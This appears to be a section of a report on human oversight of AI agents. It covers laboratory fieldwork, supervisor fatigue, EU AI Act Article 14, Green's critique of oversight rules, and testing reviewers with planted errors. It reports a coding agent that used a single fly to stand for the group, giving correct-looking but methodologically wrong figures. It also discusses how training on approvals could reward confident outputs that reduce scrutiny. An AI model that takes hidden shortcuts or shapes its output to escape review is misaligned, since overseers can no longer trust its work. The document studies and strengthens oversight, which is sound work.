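Supervisors can sample an agent's work, or plant errors to test a reviewer, only if someone gives them the time, access and authority. Builders, the companies that make agents, decide what the trace records and which controls exist. Deployers, the organisations that use agents, decide how much each supervisor has to review and whether stopping an agent will count against the supervisor. Legislators can impose duties on both builders and deployers.

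### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh of what oversight takes in practice. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's team gives an agent a task under fixed conditions, then examines its output and trace.

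One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its final figures counted as correct because they fell within the permitted margin. But the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the team's review found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed.

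Nobody could have caught the shortcut by checking the figures, because they were correct. It would do harm later, on a dataset where the chosen fly was unusual. Repeating the analysis on a second group of flies would probably have exposed it with less effort than reading the trace.

The lead researcher also described a fault that leaves the output looking normal. In another task, the agent labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one frame. The researcher's quick check was to graph the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks, so their lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. This check reveals gross mistakes but misses a one-frame shift, because the legs still appear to alternate.

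The team debated how much of the method to put in the request. A short prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. To write a long prompt, the scientist must also foresee what might go wrong, which is much of the work they hoped to delegate.

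Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The scientist with the project folder would need to know that agents sometimes compare only file names, see that 12 values differ, be able to block the agent from the file, and restore the file before the backup expires.

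In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

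They recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. The first recommendation may not help. Microsoft's final interface linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it, and people caught no more errors with it than with the standard trace.

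They recommend that, before adopting an agent, an organisation secure access to the logs it would need after an incident and the right to an independent assessment. Its definition of an incident should include a right answer reached by an unacceptable method. It should also name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun, and ensure they have time, training and relevant expertise. Teams and the organisation as a whole need review procedures too. Otherwise, the supervisor may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

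Nobody has tested these arrangements against each other. The laboratory's staff were also employed to look for faults in agents, so the fieldwork shows what such faults look like but not how often a busy user would miss them.

### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents damage the human abilities on which their safety depends. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, actions and explanations, so they approve quickly and take shortcuts. They also lose practice at the work they have to judge, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

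They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage less scrutiny.

Studies of doctors and programmers suggest that relying on AI can weaken skills or prevent people from learning them. But those studies compare people with and without AI help, so they don't show that supervising an agent is harmful in itself. Someone who checks an agent's reasoning closely may get useful practice. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has measured it in a deployed agent.

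Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

Their paper collects design features and working practices that might help. Many of the ideas come from earlier research, but the paper contains no experiment of its own. This table lists the main kinds of feature and practice.

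| Proposal | What happens | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The supervisor records a view before seeing the agent's | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Probing questions | The interface asks what assumption an approval rests on | Studies of AI-assisted search and writing |
| Breaks and rotation | Supervisors rest, or alternate between tasks | Experiments on vigilance and on monitoring automation |
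| Planted errors | The organisation inserts known errors and counts the catches | Airport baggage screening |
| Practice without AI | Supervisors regularly do the underlying task themselves | Arguments for it, but no trial |
| Separate roles | The person who approves the work does not gain from approving it | Arguments for it, but no trial |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Software records whether supervisors ask for more when the stakes rise | None, as this is a new proposal |
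| Comparing style with fatigue | Analysts check whether the agent's writing changes as supervisors tire | None, as this is a new proposal |

Almost none of this evidence comes from people supervising agents, so even the tested proposals need another trial in that setting. Recording a judgement first, for instance, suits a doctor who makes one diagnosis at a time. A supervisor can't do this for each of an agent's hundred steps, but could write down before the run what a correct result must contain. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, as the ratings in the convoy experiment suggested.

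Some of the proposals by Mitchell and colleagues involve monitoring the supervisor, for example by tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Shorter reviews may also mean either that the supervisor has stopped reading or that they have become faster with practice. Organisations can tell which by planting errors, since only an inattentive supervisor will start to miss them.

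### What the law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, builders must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Builders can put these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

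The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". An agent that stops halfway through moving files, leaving scripts broken, would arguably fail that last condition. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

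Article 14 also requires builders to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between builders and deployers. This matters because a builder can warn supervisors about the bias, but the deployer decides how much time they have for each case. Awareness may not help much anyway. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that code could pass the tests and still be wrong, but they missed 61% of the silent errors.

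None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of products already under EU safety law. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but it would not cover one that tidies a project folder, even if that agent could delete many files.

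Article 14 does not require anyone to test human supervisors, and it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. A company could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether its supervisors notice errors. A regulator could still read the word "effectively" in the article to mean that oversight has to work in practice.

Singapore's official guidance, written specifically for agents, comes closer to requiring such a test. The country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends that organisations define checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether human oversight remains effective. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* dates the framework to January 2026 and describes it as a best-practice guide, so organisations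 are not obliged to follow it.

### Oversight as an excuse

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if people can't provide it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies describe. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed systems, give officials and the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm these systems cause.

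Suppose a benefits office wants an agent to decide claims, and critics object that it rejects too many valid ones. The office responds by requiring an official to approve every decision. If the official catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, about six in seven wrongful rejections still go through. But the office can now describe the system as supervised, and the official will have approved each of those rejections.

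A rule can, however, require evidence as well as a human overseer, and Green proposes one that does. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it relied on works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved. Before the agent decided any real claims, the benefits office would have to measure how many wrongful rejections its officials catch.

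This answers much of the objection, but some difficulties remain. Companies have no equivalent of democratic review, so a regulator, insurer or large customer would have to demand the evidence instead. The evidence can also go out of date, because a new version of an agent may make different errors. And a system's errors may be so frequent or so cruel that nobody should deploy it, even if supervisors catch most of them.

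### Testing supervisors with planted errors

Airport security has tested its staff in this way for more than 20 years. The method, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the planted image, in case there is also a real threat. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that screeners also get a message when they miss a planted image.

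Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The system aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. The researchers checked screeners' scores on these images against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

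However, the planted images were easier to find than the real items, so an airport shouldn't assume that a screener who finds 90% of planted images would find 90% of real threats. Some planted images also look artificial. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in one in six images, although these had only a small effect on detection. An organisation that tests its agents' supervisors can reduce the problem by planting copies of errors its agents have actually made, because invented errors may be too obvious and overstate how many real errors the supervisors would catch.

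The planted errors must also be harmless. Changing only the text of an approval prompt is safe in itself, but an organisation that plants an error in a copy of finished work should reveal it after the review and keep a register to confirm that every copy has been removed. Supervisors should know that tests take place but not when, as the airport's screeners did. Continual testing may also improve their attention, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

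A test must also count false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not measure them properly, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. An organisation can avoid this problem by including outputs it has verified as sound. It should also record delays, because catching an error after an irreversible action is too late. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
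|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Planted errors caught before the agent would have acted | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Sound outputs wrongly rejected | 6 of 200 | 3% |

If supervisors catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the 40% catch rate is only an estimate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 28% to 54%. The organisation can conclude that its supervisors miss many errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they catch a third of them or half. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many planted errors, so 80 catches out of 200 would narrow it to about 33% to 47%.

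Comparing two designs is even harder. If supervisors catch 20 of 50 errors with the old interface and 27 of another 50 with a new one, the apparent gain is 14 percentage points. The uncertainty is about 19 points either way, so the new interface may have made no difference.

Judging individual supervisors takes more data than most organisations would expect. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. It took about 100 planted images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test has reliability r, a similar test k times as long has a reliability of

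k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the 100 images would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82, while halving them would lower it to 0.54. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. The airport also needed more images as screeners improved, because people are hard to tell apart when nearly all of them score above 90%. In the last six months, it had to plant 189 images per screener to reach 0.7, up from 93 in the first six.

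A supervisor who reviews 40 outputs a week, with errors planted in 2.9% of them, would encounter about one planted error a week and take most of a year to encounter 50. Ten supervisors together would encounter 50 in about a month. Most organisations should therefore use planted errors to assess their oversight system as a whole, and be very cautious about using them to rank individual supervisors.

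The pattern of missed errors can show what to change. EU rules prescribe extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that misses could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. These responses make sense when one supervisor repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch, or when everyone gets worse towards the end of a shift. If nearly everyone misses the same error, the organisation should change the display or add an automatic check. If supervisors recognise errors too late, the agent needs to pause before it acts. If they never open the trace because they have 60 outputs to approve in a morning, the organisation has to give them fewer.
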